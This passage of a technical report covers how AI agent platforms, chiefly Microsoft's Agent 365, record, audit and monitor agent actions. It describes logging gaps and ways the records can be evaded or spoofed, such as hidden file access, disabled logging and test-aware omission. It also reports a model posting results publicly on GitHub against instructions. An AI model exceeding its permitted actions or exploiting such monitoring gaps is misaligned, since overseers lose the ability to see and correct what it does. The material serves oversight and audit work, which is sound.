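Agent 365 is Microsoft's product for monitoring and controlling a company's agents, including those built with non-Microsoft tools. Microsoft (2026) made it generally available on 1 May, at $15 per user per month or as part of a larger licence. Microsoft's *RM558448* (2026), the product's roadmap entry, listed it as "Launched" on 28 August. Some parts were still in preview at the May release, including support for agents that take part in team workflows under their own accounts.

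How a step gets into Agent 365 depends on how the company built the agent.

#### Agents built in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio lets employees build agents with little or no programming, and its runtime sends telemetry to Agent 365 without any action by the builder. Microsoft documents three kinds of event. The first records an invocation of the agent, including the agent's identifier, the user's name and network address, and the incoming message. The second records a tool call with its arguments and result, and the third records the agent's reply.

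Microsoft's example events come from a question about the weather in Seattle. The invocation event has only a start time, the reply event five seconds later has only an end time, and the tool event has only a start time. A reader could calculate how long the whole run took but not how long the tool took, although Microsoft lists start and end times among the fields for tool calls.

For the €480 refund, events like these would identify the customer, the tool and the amount. None of the three kinds of event records a model call, so they would not show which model generated the payment request. The examples also have no field for the agent's version.

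Copilot Studio sends this telemetry only for authenticated sessions, so a customer chat that doesn't require sign-in produces none. It also redacts sensitive data and truncates long tool arguments and results.

#### Agents built in code

Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts* describes three ways to record the steps of agents that a company writes itself. Microsoft recommends its OpenTelemetry library, which it calls a "distro". An older library still works, but Microsoft no longer recommends it for new projects. Developers can also send spans directly if they already have an OpenTelemetry system or use a language that the older library doesn't support, such as Java.

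Microsoft presents the recommended library as needing one import and one function call, but the developer must also supply a way to obtain access tokens and set the agent's and the organisation's identifiers before the framework creates any spans. Framework support varies by programming language. For example, LangChain works with the Python and Node.js versions of the library, while Microsoft's Semantic Kernel works with the Python and .NET versions but not Node.js. For operations that the library doesn't detect, developers manually wrap their code in a "scope", which opens a span before the operation and closes it afterwards.

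Microsoft requires much more data than OpenTelemetry does. To pass validation for Microsoft's agent store, a tool span needs 17 attributes, including the user's email address and the tool call's arguments and result, which are opt-in in OpenTelemetry. Microsoft makes the error type and the agent's version optional. Its list has no attribute, required or optional, for an approver, a business rule or a refund number.

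Developers have more freedom over what their agents report when the agents don't go through store validation. Microsoft documents a setting in the older library that removes incoming messages from invocation spans. It also warns that the data Agent 365 receives from third-party agents depends on what the developer chooses to send. A shop that buys a refund agent from a software company should ask what the agent reports.

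#### How Agent 365 checks the sender

Each registered agent has an identifier in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. To send spans, the agent's software needs an access token from Entra. The token contains the agent's identifier and a permission to write telemetry, which one of the customer's administrators must have approved.

The software then sends the spans to a web address that contains the same identifier. Agent 365 compares the identifier in the address with those in the token and in each span. If they don't match, it refuses the request with an error that Microsoft's troubleshooting guide lists as "agent identity mismatch". It also rejects spans that name a different customer organisation.

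The check stops one agent's spans from accidentally being recorded under another agent's name. It also stops an outsider without valid credentials from adding entries to the refund agent's history. But it doesn't test whether the contents are true. If the harness reports a refund of €48 but pays €480, the identifiers still match.

The check is also weaker for agents that a company creates from a shared template, which Microsoft calls a *blueprint*. Microsoft's *Integrate agent observability using direct OTel* explains that these agents have no credentials of their own, and that the blueprint obtains tokens for them. Anyone who controls the blueprint's credentials could therefore report steps as any agent made from it, and Agent 365 would accept them.

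#### Where the spans go

Once Agent 365 accepts a span, it can pass the data to three Microsoft products:

- *Defender*, the security product, puts each operation in a table called `CloudAppEvents`, which analysts can search. It also has views for browsing individual runs.
- *Purview*, the compliance product, applies audit, retention and data-protection rules.
- The *Microsoft 365 admin centre* lists the company's agents and their activity.

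All three depend on an `invoke_agent` span at the root of the run. If the developer leaves it out, analysts can still find the payment call by searching Defender's table, but the run doesn't appear in Defender's browsing views, Purview or the admin centre. The admin centre reads only the root span, so an administrator has to use Defender to see the €480 call.

Defender's operation names also suggest what reported a tool call: a library for `ExecuteToolBySDK`, a gateway for `ExecuteToolByGateway` or a tool server for `ExecuteToolByMCPServer`. The field name `AgentId` can mislead analysts. LevelBlue found that this field holds the *calling* agent, or only zeros when a person started the run, while `TargetAgentId` holds the agent that did the work. A search for the refund agent in `AgentId` alone would miss every run that a customer started.

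Microsoft states that Purview's audit log includes agents' calls to tools, but that its legal search and retention features support only exchanges between agents and people. A lawyer who uses legal search to look for the refund could therefore find the conversation but miss the payment call.

### Agents on other companies' platforms

Both vendors say they can also cover agents built elsewhere. Salesforce describes its MuleSoft Agent Fabric as a single place to register, manage, govern and observe every agent, wherever a company built it. In May, Microsoft announced a preview feature that lets Agent 365 find agents on Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud and add them to its inventory. It said administrators would soon be able to use Agent 365 to start, stop and delete those agents.

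An inventory entry shows that an agent exists but doesn't contain its steps. In LevelBlue's guide to building a custom agent, registering the agent with Microsoft's tool adds it to the admin centre's list but produces no activity data, and spans appear only when the Agent 365 library wraps the agent's work. Similarly, Microsoft requires developers of third-party agents, including those on Amazon's or Google's platform, to integrate them explicitly before their activity reaches Agent 365.

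Even within Microsoft's own products, it isn't always clear which agents need added code to record their steps. Microsoft says that agents built in Foundry, its platform for developers, send data to Agent 365 automatically under an active licence or trial, but LevelBlue's guide groups Foundry agents with custom code and says that they need the library. A shop can settle this most quickly by running one test refund and looking for it in Defender.

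A company considering any platform, including Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and ServiceNow, should test which steps the platform records without custom code, which ones developers must wrap in code, and whether it can export a complete run.

### What the vendor does and what the shop still has to do

| | Agentforce | Copilot Studio with Agent 365 | Custom code with Agent 365 |
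|---|---|---|---|
| What writes the record | Salesforce's runtime | Microsoft's runtime | A library or the developer's own code |
| Setup | Data 360 and tracing features | Agent 365 licence and Defender connection | The same, plus a registered identity, a permission and code |
| Model calls | Recorded | Not among the documented events | Recorded if the library supports the framework or the developer adds a scope |
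| Agent version | In the "moments" table | Not in the documented examples | Optional |
| Route to an outside tool | One session per request, in beta | Through Azure, with a forwarding program | The library can send to several tools at once |

On Agentforce and Copilot Studio, the vendor does work that would otherwise take a team of engineers. Its runtime creates the spans, gives each one an identifier and links it to its parent. The vendor also stores the data and builds the dashboards. This work is easy to get wrong. For example, Microsoft's instructions for sending spans directly require developers to set the conversation and channel identifiers on every span, because nothing copies them automatically. If a parent identifier is missing, the tool call is detached from its run.

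A runtime can record that the agent called `issue_refund` with an amount of 480, but the shop still has to supply the business context, such as its €250 limit that day or the fact that order 8841 was an espresso machine.

The shop is also responsible for approvals that employees give outside the platform. The supervisor approved the refund in the shop's own approval system, where neither vendor's runtime can record it. The shop can add that approval to the trace without writing instrumentation by making the approval check one of the agent's tools. The agent calls `check_approval` before paying, and the approval system returns the approval number, approver, amount and rule version. The runtime records this reply like any other tool result. The payment tool should require a valid approval number so that the agent can't skip the check.

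The same method works for calls to outside systems. The runtime records only what the payment company sends back, so the shop should make sure its payment tool returns the refund number RF-5519 and not just "success". Replies should be short, because Copilot Studio truncates long ones. The shop should also check that the vendor's redaction leaves the numbers readable.

For agents built elsewhere, the shop or its supplier must do almost everything, including enforcing the rules. Microsoft states that Agent 365 doesn't enforce how third-party agents behave while they run. If the shop's own refund agent ignores the €250 limit, Agent 365 may record the payment, but the shop's code has to prevent it.

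### Arguments for and against platform-native recording

The best argument for native recording is that the person who builds an agent can't forget to add it. A customer-support manager who knows nothing about tracing can build a Copilot Studio agent in an afternoon, and the runtime will still report its tool calls. With a library, coverage depends on each developer remembering to instrument each operation. In a company with 200 agents, the ones with the poorest documentation would probably also have the most gaps in their traces.

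Microsoft's claim that no extra steps are needed applies to developers, but administrators must still obtain a licence, assign it to at least one user and connect Defender. In LevelBlue's lab, Microsoft's service accepted telemetry for days while Defender's table stayed empty because Defender wasn't connected. Agent 365 also stores nothing from before the customer's licence or trial began, so a shop that signs up after a disputed refund will find no record of it there.

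Another advantage is a uniform format, which lets an analyst write one search for all the company's agents. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio's telemetry follows OpenTelemetry's conventions and is consistent with that of agents built in code, but its own examples use different field names. Copilot Studio's events store a tool's arguments in `gen_ai.tool.arguments` and its result in `gen_ai.event.content`, while Microsoft's example for custom agents uses `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. Defender converts attributes to its own field names, which may hide the difference from analysts there, but a company that collects both kinds of telemetry in another tool may have to translate between them.

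The main argument against native recording is lock-in. After two years on Agentforce, a company's history will be in Salesforce's tables, and its reports and saved searches will use Salesforce's field names. If it didn't export sessions as they happened, it can't use the 72-hour interface to retrieve the full history when it leaves. Copilot Studio has a similar obstacle. HoneyHive, which sells a monitoring tool for AI agents, says its customers receive Copilot Studio traces through Azure's Application Insights service and a small program that forwards them. The conversion skips general log messages.

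The vendor also chooses the fields to suit a typical customer. Microsoft asks for each user's network address, which helps a security team investigate a stolen account, but has no standard field for the supervisor who approved €480. A shop can ask for a new field but can't add one itself, because it doesn't control the runtime.

Salesforce's trace holds only the agent's steps and the model's stated reasoning, which isn't always the real reason for a decision. The company's marketing claim that its tools reveal "exactly how agents make decisions" is therefore overstated.

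Native recording is a good minimum for every agent, and it may be all a shop needs for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours. For an agent that pays refunds, the shop should also export traces from the first day and have the agent's tools return the approval and refund numbers that the vendor's fields leave out.

### One refund across two platforms

Suppose the shop's service agent runs on Agentforce, but the refund agent is a Python program the shop's developers wrote and connected to Agent 365. The customer writes to the service agent, which hands the case to the refund agent through an Agentforce action.

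Agentforce creates a trace for the conversation. Its last relevant step is an action that sent a request to an outside address and received a reply. The request carries no trace identifier, so the refund agent's library generates a new one. Agent 365 then receives a run that looks complete, in which a program asked for a refund and the payment company paid it. The customer's message is in one trace and the payment is in the other, with no identifier in common. A reviewer could match them by time on a quiet day, but would be guessing during a sale, when several hand-overs happen within the same few seconds.

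```
Without a shared identifier

trace 7f3a    service-agent
              └── hand_over_refund

trace c91e    refund-agent
              └── issue_refund

With a shared identifier

trace 7f3a    service-agent
              └── hand_over_refund
                  └── refund-agent
                      └── issue_refund
```

To repair the break, the Agentforce action must send the trace identifier `7f3a` and its own span identifier with the task. The refund agent's code reads both before it creates its first span. It then uses `7f3a` instead of generating a new trace identifier, and sets the Agentforce span as the first span's parent. Every later span in the refund agent's run inherits `7f3a`.

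Each platform initially holds only its own spans, so the shop also needs a place to combine them. Microsoft's library can send the refund agent's spans to Agent 365 and an outside tool at the same time. A program can fetch the Agentforce session through Salesforce's export interface and send it to the same tool, which can then show all the spans in a single tree. This works only if the exported session has the same trace and span identifiers that the action sent, so the developers should check that with a test refund.

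Microsoft links separate agents differently in Agent 365. It tells developers to give both agents the same conversation identifier and to mark the second agent's run as a call from another agent. The run should also identify the caller, and Microsoft provides separate attributes for a caller with no Entra registration, such as an Agentforce agent. The hand-over should therefore also include the conversation identifier. With these attributes, an analyst in Defender can at least see that the request came from the service agent, even though the customer's original message is still in Salesforce.

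The trace can break again while the refund agent waits for approval. The program running the agent keeps the trace identifiers in memory, and it may stop during the seven minutes before the supervisor responds. If it restarts without them, the payment is recorded in a third trace. Microsoft's library has a scope for output that an agent produces after its original span has closed, but the developer must save the span's details beforehand to link the output to it. For the refund, the developers should save the trace, span and conversation identifiers with the approval request and restore them when the supervisor responds.

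When the sending platform can't attach a trace identifier to an outgoing call, the shop can pass the Agentforce session identifier as an ordinary argument of the action, next to the order number. The refund agent can then be set to store it on its first span. The two traces remain separate, but a reviewer who starts from refund RF-5519 can copy the session identifier into a Salesforce search and read what the customer wrote.

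## What platform logs leave out

An auditor who searches the shop's records for a refund call and finds nothing cannot tell from that result alone whether the agent never made the call or made it without leaving a record. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how a log can miss an event. The vendor's software may have a defect, the service that receives the records may have dropped one, or the company may never have turned on a required setting or bought the necessary licence. The vendor may also have chosen not to log that kind of event, or the activity may have happened outside the platform. The cause affects where the auditor should look next, because text that a vendor deliberately keeps out of one log may be in another store, while a defect may leave no copy anywhere.

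### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It can read a company's files to answer an employee's questions. Microsoft 365 keeps a central record of user and administrator activity, called the *unified audit log*. When Copilot summarises a file, the log should include a `CopilotInteraction` record that names the file.

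On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file while the audit log showed no file access. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he says he came across the problem by chance while generating audit records to test a product feature. He then found that he could reproduce it whenever he liked with an ordinary request.

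Korman says the log was empty in these cases, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. If the second account is right, an investigator could have seen that an employee used Copilot at 16:20, but not that Copilot had read the supplier price list.

The flaw described in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, hid access to files but did not grant it, though the title could suggest otherwise. Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may already open, so the people best placed to exploit the flaw were employees with legitimate access, such as someone collecting documents before leaving for a competitor.

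#### From the report to the fix

Korman reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). Most of the dates below come from his account. heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, is the source for the 2024 talk, and AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* is the source for the date of the fix.

| Date | Event |
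|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, describes the logging problem at the Black Hat security conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the flaw and reports it |
| 7 July | MSRC changes the report's status to "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Korman sees that Copilot's behaviour has changed, although the status has not |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells Korman that a full fix will arrive on 17 August and that he may publish from 18 August |
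| 14 August | Microsoft tells Korman on a call that it has no plans to disclose the flaw |
| 17 August | Microsoft releases the fix |
| 22 August | Office 365 for IT Pros publishes a retest in which the audit record lists the files Copilot read |

Korman learned about Bargury's earlier disclosure only after writing his own account. It is unclear whether Bargury had also sent Microsoft a formal report. Even so, anyone who attended or watched the talk could have known about the gap for a year before the fix.

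#### Microsoft's reasons for not announcing it

Korman asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it assigns CVEs when customers must act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's policy. heise reports that Microsoft had promised in 2024 to assign CVEs to critical flaws in cloud services even when customers had nothing to install.

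Microsoft then gave a different reason, saying it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this is consistent with the policy but disagrees with the policy. The Microsoft Security Response Center has since published at least one Copilot CVE that required no customer action, *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, so a flaw can receive a CVE even when customers don't need to act.

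The severity rating explains the missing CVE, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft chose not to notify customers another way. An automatic update corrects only future records, so a company that had cleared an employee in June because the log showed no access to a file would have had reason to reopen the case. Korman gives the example of organisations that may rely on the log to meet the safeguard requirements of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Announcing the flaw before the fix on 17 August would have shown dishonest employees how to keep their activity out of the log, but the fix largely ended that risk.

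Microsoft appears not to have commented publicly on the flaw since. The OECD entry lists a 21 August headline from The Register calling the company "mum".

Microsoft rated and fixed the flaw, which is good evidence that it existed. There is much weaker evidence of how widely it affected logs. Korman first came across the problem by chance, and he reasons from this that any company with Copilot licences probably has an incorrect log. However, he has no screenshot of that first occurrence, and Microsoft has not published a count of affected records.

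### A fault that returned after the fix

Shortly after the Copilot fix, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a different defect in Copilot Studio. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that four kinds of administrative action left no audit record, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. The four were changing an agent's sign-in settings, changing its connection with Application Insights (which can store the agent's conversations), sharing the agent, and publishing it.

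Together, these gaps could have hidden data theft. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its sign-in requirement, turned off conversation logging and published the new version. They could then have questioned the agent anonymously from outside the company. The conversation would have left no `CopilotInteraction` record either, since Microsoft creates those only for signed-in users.

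Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing. On 13 November, Datadog reported that the events for changes to sign-in and to Application Insights had stopped again. These are the two changes an intruder would most want to hide. Microsoft planned another fix for January, but in March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. Datadog was still seeing the events only occasionally or not at all.

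Both companies observed the original defect, so it is well established. Only Datadog observed the recurrence, in its own tests, and it may depend on some condition in Datadog's setup that neither company has identified. For a deployer, an intermittent gap is in some ways worse than a complete one, because a log that records some sign-in changes appears to work, whereas an administrator may eventually notice if it never records any.

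Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied that it was logging as intended and updated the documentation.

### Records that Agent 365 rejects or discards

The service that receives a span may not keep it, even if the agent's software created it correctly. Microsoft documents several ways data can go missing when developers send spans directly to Agent 365. It warns that "A 200 OK is not proof of ingestion", referring to the standard web response for a successful request.

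Agent 365 accepts four operation names, `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool`, `chat` and `output_messages`, and rejects spans with any other name. Developers can easily use the wrong one, because Defender displays model calls as `InferenceCall` while the span must use `chat`. When spans are rejected, the response still has status code 200, but the `partialSuccess` field gives the number rejected. A program that checks only the status code will treat the loss as a success. If the refund agent used the wrong name only for its model calls, Defender would show the €480 payment with no model call before it, and a reviewer might conclude that ordinary code had issued the refund.

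A missing licence is harder to detect. If no user in the customer's organisation has a suitable licence, Agent 365 returns code 200 and an empty `partialSuccess` field, as it does when it accepts everything, but the data never appears. If the only licence holder left the shop and an administrator took back the licence, the refund agent would presumably keep receiving success responses while its record stopped.

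If a run's root span is missing, the run does not appear in Defender's agent views or the admin centre, so a supervisor who relies on them would think the agent had been idle.

Other failures return an error. Agent 365 refuses requests larger than one megabyte and limits how often a program can send requests. A developer has to write code that splits large requests and that waits and retries when the program reaches the rate limit. Without the retry code, the log would tend to miss records from the busiest periods, such as the first day of a sale.

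Microsoft advises developers to check a new agent by reading the response code and the `partialSuccess` field, waiting about five minutes, and then searching Defender for the spans. It gives no figures on how often records fail to arrive, so deployers have to measure this themselves.

### Settings and licences that were never in place

Security teams often copy Microsoft's logs into a central system to search them alongside records from other products. Five separate groups of settings control which logs arrive. Each group has its own administration page and permissions, and none of them checks the others. Graslie (2026), in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You*, a reference sheet for the training organisation SANS, argues that many teams assume the copies are complete because the unified audit log is switched on.

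One of these settings is a subscription called `Audit.General`. If it lapses, activity from Teams, Copilot and Power Platform (the product family that includes Copilot Studio) stops reaching the tools that depend on it, without an error message. Sign-in records have a separate setting and never reach the central system unless someone configures it. Without those records, an investigator might know that an account had changed the refund agent but not where its user had signed in.

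A connected table can also be incomplete by default. According to Graslie, the widely used `OfficeActivity` table covers roughly 40% of the activity in the unified audit log, and nothing in the table indicates that the rest is missing. The table may omit whole types of activity rather than a random share of events, so an analyst who finds no Copilot records in it should first check whether it is supposed to contain them.

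Microsoft includes audit records for its own Copilots in the standard service, but it records the use of other companies' AI applications only for customers that enable pay-as-you-go billing, which charges by the number of records. A company that lets its staff use several assistants but hasn't enabled this billing could have a detailed log for Copilot and nothing for the others.

Vendors can also change what a licence includes. Microsoft once limited a set of Microsoft 365 logs to customers with the more expensive Audit Premium subscription, but later extended them to customers on cheaper plans. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a playbook for these logs.

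### Text that Microsoft keeps out of the audit log

Copilot audit records have no field for the text of prompts or responses, so even a complete record leaves out what the employee and Copilot wrote. Microsoft's field list covers the user, the time, the application, the agent's name and version, the model, and the files that Copilot read. For each message, the record includes an identifier and whether the message was a prompt or a response.

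*Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, says that Microsoft deliberately left the text of prompts out of the audit log. Prompts may contain personal or confidential information, and many administrators can read the log. If it included prompt text, an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect a large amount of company information from one place. The guide compares the design with email, where the audit log leaves out the subject line and body. This explanation is Splunk's, not Microsoft's, but it fits how other systems treat content, including OpenTelemetry's advice not to capture prompts by default.

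Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the unified audit log includes the text of prompts and responses. One Microsoft Purview page says that the log captures "prompts and responses", but *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, by a Microsoft employee (davidrobbins, 2026), states that audit logs do not include the text. The field list supports davidrobbins, so the other page probably means that the log records that each prompt and response occurred.

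#### Where to find the text

Copilot's prompts and responses are in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Investigators can retrieve them with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence in legal cases, and authorised staff can read them in Purview's activity viewer. Text from Security Copilot, a separate assistant for security teams, can appear in the viewer only if the organisation allows Purview to access it.

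An eDiscovery search can leave out important material. A keyword search returns only messages that contain the keyword, so if an employee asks about "the espresso refund" and then writes "approve it", a search for "espresso" misses the second message. As davidrobbins explains, an optional setting adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match. Copilot also saves facts about a user for later conversations. It stores these "memories" as contact entries, so a search limited to Copilot messages won't find them, even if one influenced an answer.

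If an employee edits the refund policy after Copilot reads it, the audit record will still identify the file, but the file will no longer contain the text Copilot read. Microsoft offers a policy that preserves the version Copilot used, but an administrator has to set it up beforehand.

Storing the text separately from the audit log is a reasonable way to protect privacy, provided that investigators know both stores exist and can match their records. The audit record can show that Copilot read the refund policy at 14:02, but an investigator needs the mailbox copy to find out whether the employee asked for a summary or for a way around the €250 limit. The audit record also has a flag for when Microsoft's detector finds a possible attack hidden in a file. A reviewer needs the text to check whether the detector was right.

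#### Fields that began on a certain date

Vendors add new types of record over time and don't usually add them for earlier events. Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators' management of Copilot agents would begin to appear in the unified audit log between late October and mid-November 2025. A search for who deployed an agent in September 2025 may therefore find nothing, even if every setting was correct.

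Before an update in March 2024, the field for files was empty in Copilot's meeting records, according to Microsoft's *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions*. An old record that lists no file could mean that Copilot read nothing, that the record predates the update, or that Korman's flaw removed the file's name. To tell which is true, a company would need a dated history of its vendor's logging changes and known faults.

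### AI use outside the platform

A platform can record only activity that passes through it or that its sensors detect. Suppose the refund agent hands a difficult complaint to an employee. She pastes it into an AI assistant on her own phone, follows its advice, and issues the refund on the payment company's website. The agent's trace would end with the hand-over. The payment company's ledger would show a refund issued by an employee, and the shop would have no record that an AI system had influenced the decision.

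AI applications can also read company files through a *connector*, which lets an outside service retrieve documents with an employee's permissions. Microsoft warns in a white paper that connectors can move Microsoft 365 data into external systems. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this warning, since the paper compares competing products with Copilot. The concern about records is still sound, because Microsoft could log the retrieval of a file but cannot see what the other service does with the contents afterwards.

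Microsoft can record some use of outside AI applications through data-protection controls on a company's network or in the browser. These controls work only where the company has installed them and enabled the billing described above. They would not normally record the use of these applications on an employee's own phone over a mobile network.

### Testing a log with known actions

A deployer can look for many of these gaps by *seeding* actions, which means carrying out harmless actions whose details it knows and checking that each one appears in the log. Datadog Security Labs found the Copilot Studio defect this way. Its researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two Copilot Studio activities. The researchers waited 24 hours in case the other records were late, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of events.

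For the shop, a first set of tests might look like this:

| Seeded action | Record to look for | Possible cause if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Copilot to summarise a test file, phrasing the request in several ways | `CopilotInteraction` records that name the file | A defect like the one Korman found |
| Change a test agent's sign-in setting and publish the agent | One record for each change | A defect like the one Datadog found |
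| Send Agent 365 one run with a root span, a model call and a tool call | Three rows in Defender's table and one run in its agent view | A rejected operation name, an unassigned licence or a missing root span |
| Ask the refund agent for €480 without approval | The refused call, with the amount and the rule | The platform logs only calls that run |
| Use an outside AI application on a company laptop | An `AIAppInteraction` record | No billing or no browser control |

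Each action should include a unique marker, such as a file called `test-4417`. The tester should write down the exact time and the expected fields before looking at the log. Otherwise, the tester can easily mistake a similar record for the right one.

The tester should then search every store that an investigator would use. If a record is in Microsoft's log but not in the shop's central system, the cause is probably a subscription or an export setting. If it is in neither, the cause is further upstream. Graslie's sheet includes commands for checking the subscriptions and the audit settings of individual mailboxes, which can help locate the fault.

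The shop should repeat the tests on a schedule and after any change to the platform, its licences or the agent's code, because Datadog's events disappeared again within weeks of a confirmed fix.

#### What seeded tests cannot detect

Seeded tests cover only the actions someone thought to try. Before August 2025, a tester who asked Copilot for a normal summary would have seen a correct record and approved the log. Varying the request improves the chance of finding a gap, but nobody can test every request an employee might make.

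Small tests also miss rare faults. If a log loses 1% of events at random, a test with 20 actions has about an 82% chance of missing the fault. The shop would need about 300 actions for a 95% chance of catching at least one loss. Real losses often cluster in busy periods or after updates, so even 300 actions on a quiet Sunday could miss them.

A test also can't rule out deliberate omission. Anyone who controls the logging software and can recognise a test could record the test actions correctly and leave out others. Markers such as `test-4417` make tests easier to recognise, so a company worried that its administrators or supplier might do this should use realistic names and keep the list of test actions from them.

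A test also cannot repair or assess old records. A company that ran its first test on 18 August 2025 would have seen Copilot's file access in the log but learned nothing about the summaries its employees had requested in July.

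## Watching agents while they run

Suppose the shop releases version 3.3 of its refund agent, and a mistake in the new prompt makes the agent refund customers who only asked where their parcel was. It issues 40 wrong refunds an hour, at an average of €60 each. The platform records every refund correctly, but none needs approval because they are all below the €250 limit. The shop loses about €2,400 an hour until someone acts on those records.

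### From a record to an intervention

The agent issues the first wrong refund at 09:00. When the payment call ends, the harness sends the call's span to the platform, usually in a batch with others. The platform has to receive, convert and index the batch before a rule can search it, a stage called *ingestion*. Microsoft advises waiting five minutes before a search in Defender, which gives a rough idea of the delay but doesn't guarantee how soon an alert will arrive.

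A program then checks the stored record. A *rule check* compares fields with a fixed condition, such as more than 15 refunds in an hour. It is fast and takes little compute, but it would be useless here if the shop normally pays 50 refunds an hour, because the limit would have to be above 50. A *model check* uses a second language model to judge the record, for example whether the customer had requested a refund. It could catch the first wrong payment, but it needs the customer's message, which a default OpenTelemetry trace doesn't contain, and it will sometimes be wrong.

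If the check finds a problem, the platform sends an alert. Someone has to see it, open the run and decide whether the agent is at fault. That person also needs the authority and the means to stop the agent. If the platform can only stop every agent at once, a manager may well spend longer confirming the fault before doing so.

At 09:25, the support manager withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds. This stops further wrong refunds but doesn't recover the money already paid. To reverse the earlier wrong refunds, she needs the payment company's reference number for each one and a way to separate them from the genuine refunds the agent issued in the same 25 minutes. The payment company may be able to cancel refunds it has accepted but not completed. For the rest, the shop has to ask customers to return the money.

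### What the delay costs

A simple formula estimates the loss:

```
harm before intervention = actions per hour × loss per action × total delay in hours
```

If ingestion takes 5 minutes and the response takes 20, the shop loses €1,000 (40 × €60 × 25/60) on 16 or 17 wrong refunds.

Because the delays add up, shortening the longest one usually saves the most. Instant ingestion would save the shop €200, while halving the response time would save €400. If an alert arrived at 22:00 and nobody read it until 08:00, the shop would lose about €24,200, and a faster dashboard would do little to reduce that loss.

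The 25-minute figure also depends on the check reacting to the first wrong refund. A rule that reacts to the sixteenth refund in an hour would add about 22 minutes and almost double the loss if the agent issued no genuine refunds in that time.

The formula works for harm that accumulates at a steady rate. If an agent emails the shop's customer list to a stranger, that one action does nearly all the damage, and an alert after 5 minutes is hardly better than one after 25. The formula also leaves out any money the shop recovers.

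Capping the number of actions can limit the loss without a faster response. If the payment tool blocks the eleventh refund in an hour until someone has checked the first ten, wrong refunds can cost at most about €600 in that hour, even if the manager is at lunch. The cap would also delay genuine refunds on a busy day, so the shop has to set it above its normal traffic or accept some waiting.

A shop can measure its own delay by triggering a refund that should raise an alert, then timing how long the alert takes to reach the manager's phone and how long the manager takes to stop the agent. It should run this test at night as well as during the day.

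### Checks before the action

Monitoring that runs after an agent acts can stop it from repeating a wrong refund, but can't prevent the first one. To do that, the harness or a gateway has to hold the call until a check allows it. Whether this check is needed depends on what the shop can undo.

| Side effect | What the shop can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| New delivery address in the order database | Restore the old address, if the parcel hasn't left |
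| Refund that the payment company hasn't completed | Ask the payment company to cancel it |
| Completed refund | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Email with another customer's details | Tell both customers; the recipient has already seen the details |
| Post on a public website | Delete it; copies may remain |
| Deletion of records with no backup | Nothing |

Only an advance check can prevent the harm in the last three rows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild example involving a model that works alone for long periods. The model was taking part in a competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen and used the method, and several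 later records cite the post. The information was harmless, but if it had been customer data, OpenAI could not have recalled it either.

#### What an advance check costs in time

Nian and colleagues used a program called Aegis to test the common objection that advance checks slow an agent down. Aegis sits between the model's request for a tool call and the code that would carry it out. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested inside other data, scans it for signs of risk, and compares the call with the deployer's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or marks it as pending until a human reviews it on a dashboard.

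Aegis also records each call it intercepts, with the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision. A refused refund therefore gets its own entry, which the OpenTelemetry conventions don't ensure. Aegis signs the records so that an auditor can detect later changes.

Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. For 95% of calls it was at most 14.7 milliseconds, and for 99% at most 23.1. These times include extracting the text, the network round trip to the checking service, classifying the text and applying the policies. A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a one-second call. The measurement doesn't include the time a pending call spends waiting for a person. It also wouldn't apply to a check that calls a second language model, because that would add the time of another model call.

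The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). However, the researchers selected the attacks, and even if the 48 had been a random sample of real ones, a system that misses about 6% of attacks could still have blocked them all. The harmless calls were routine operations such as database queries and file reads, so the error rate for refunds could be quite different. Nian and colleagues built Aegis and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

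This kind of tool would probably have allowed version 3.3's wrong refunds, because a €60 refund on a genuine order contains no suspicious text and breaks no rule about amounts. To stop such refunds, the shop would need a policy that ties each one to something the agent can't control, such as a complaint form the customer submitted for that order.

The shop also has to decide what the harness does when the checking service is down. Letting calls through removes the protection without anyone noticing, while holding them stops all refunds. Holding payments and letting order lookups through would be a sensible compromise for most shops.

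#### Tools that accept anything

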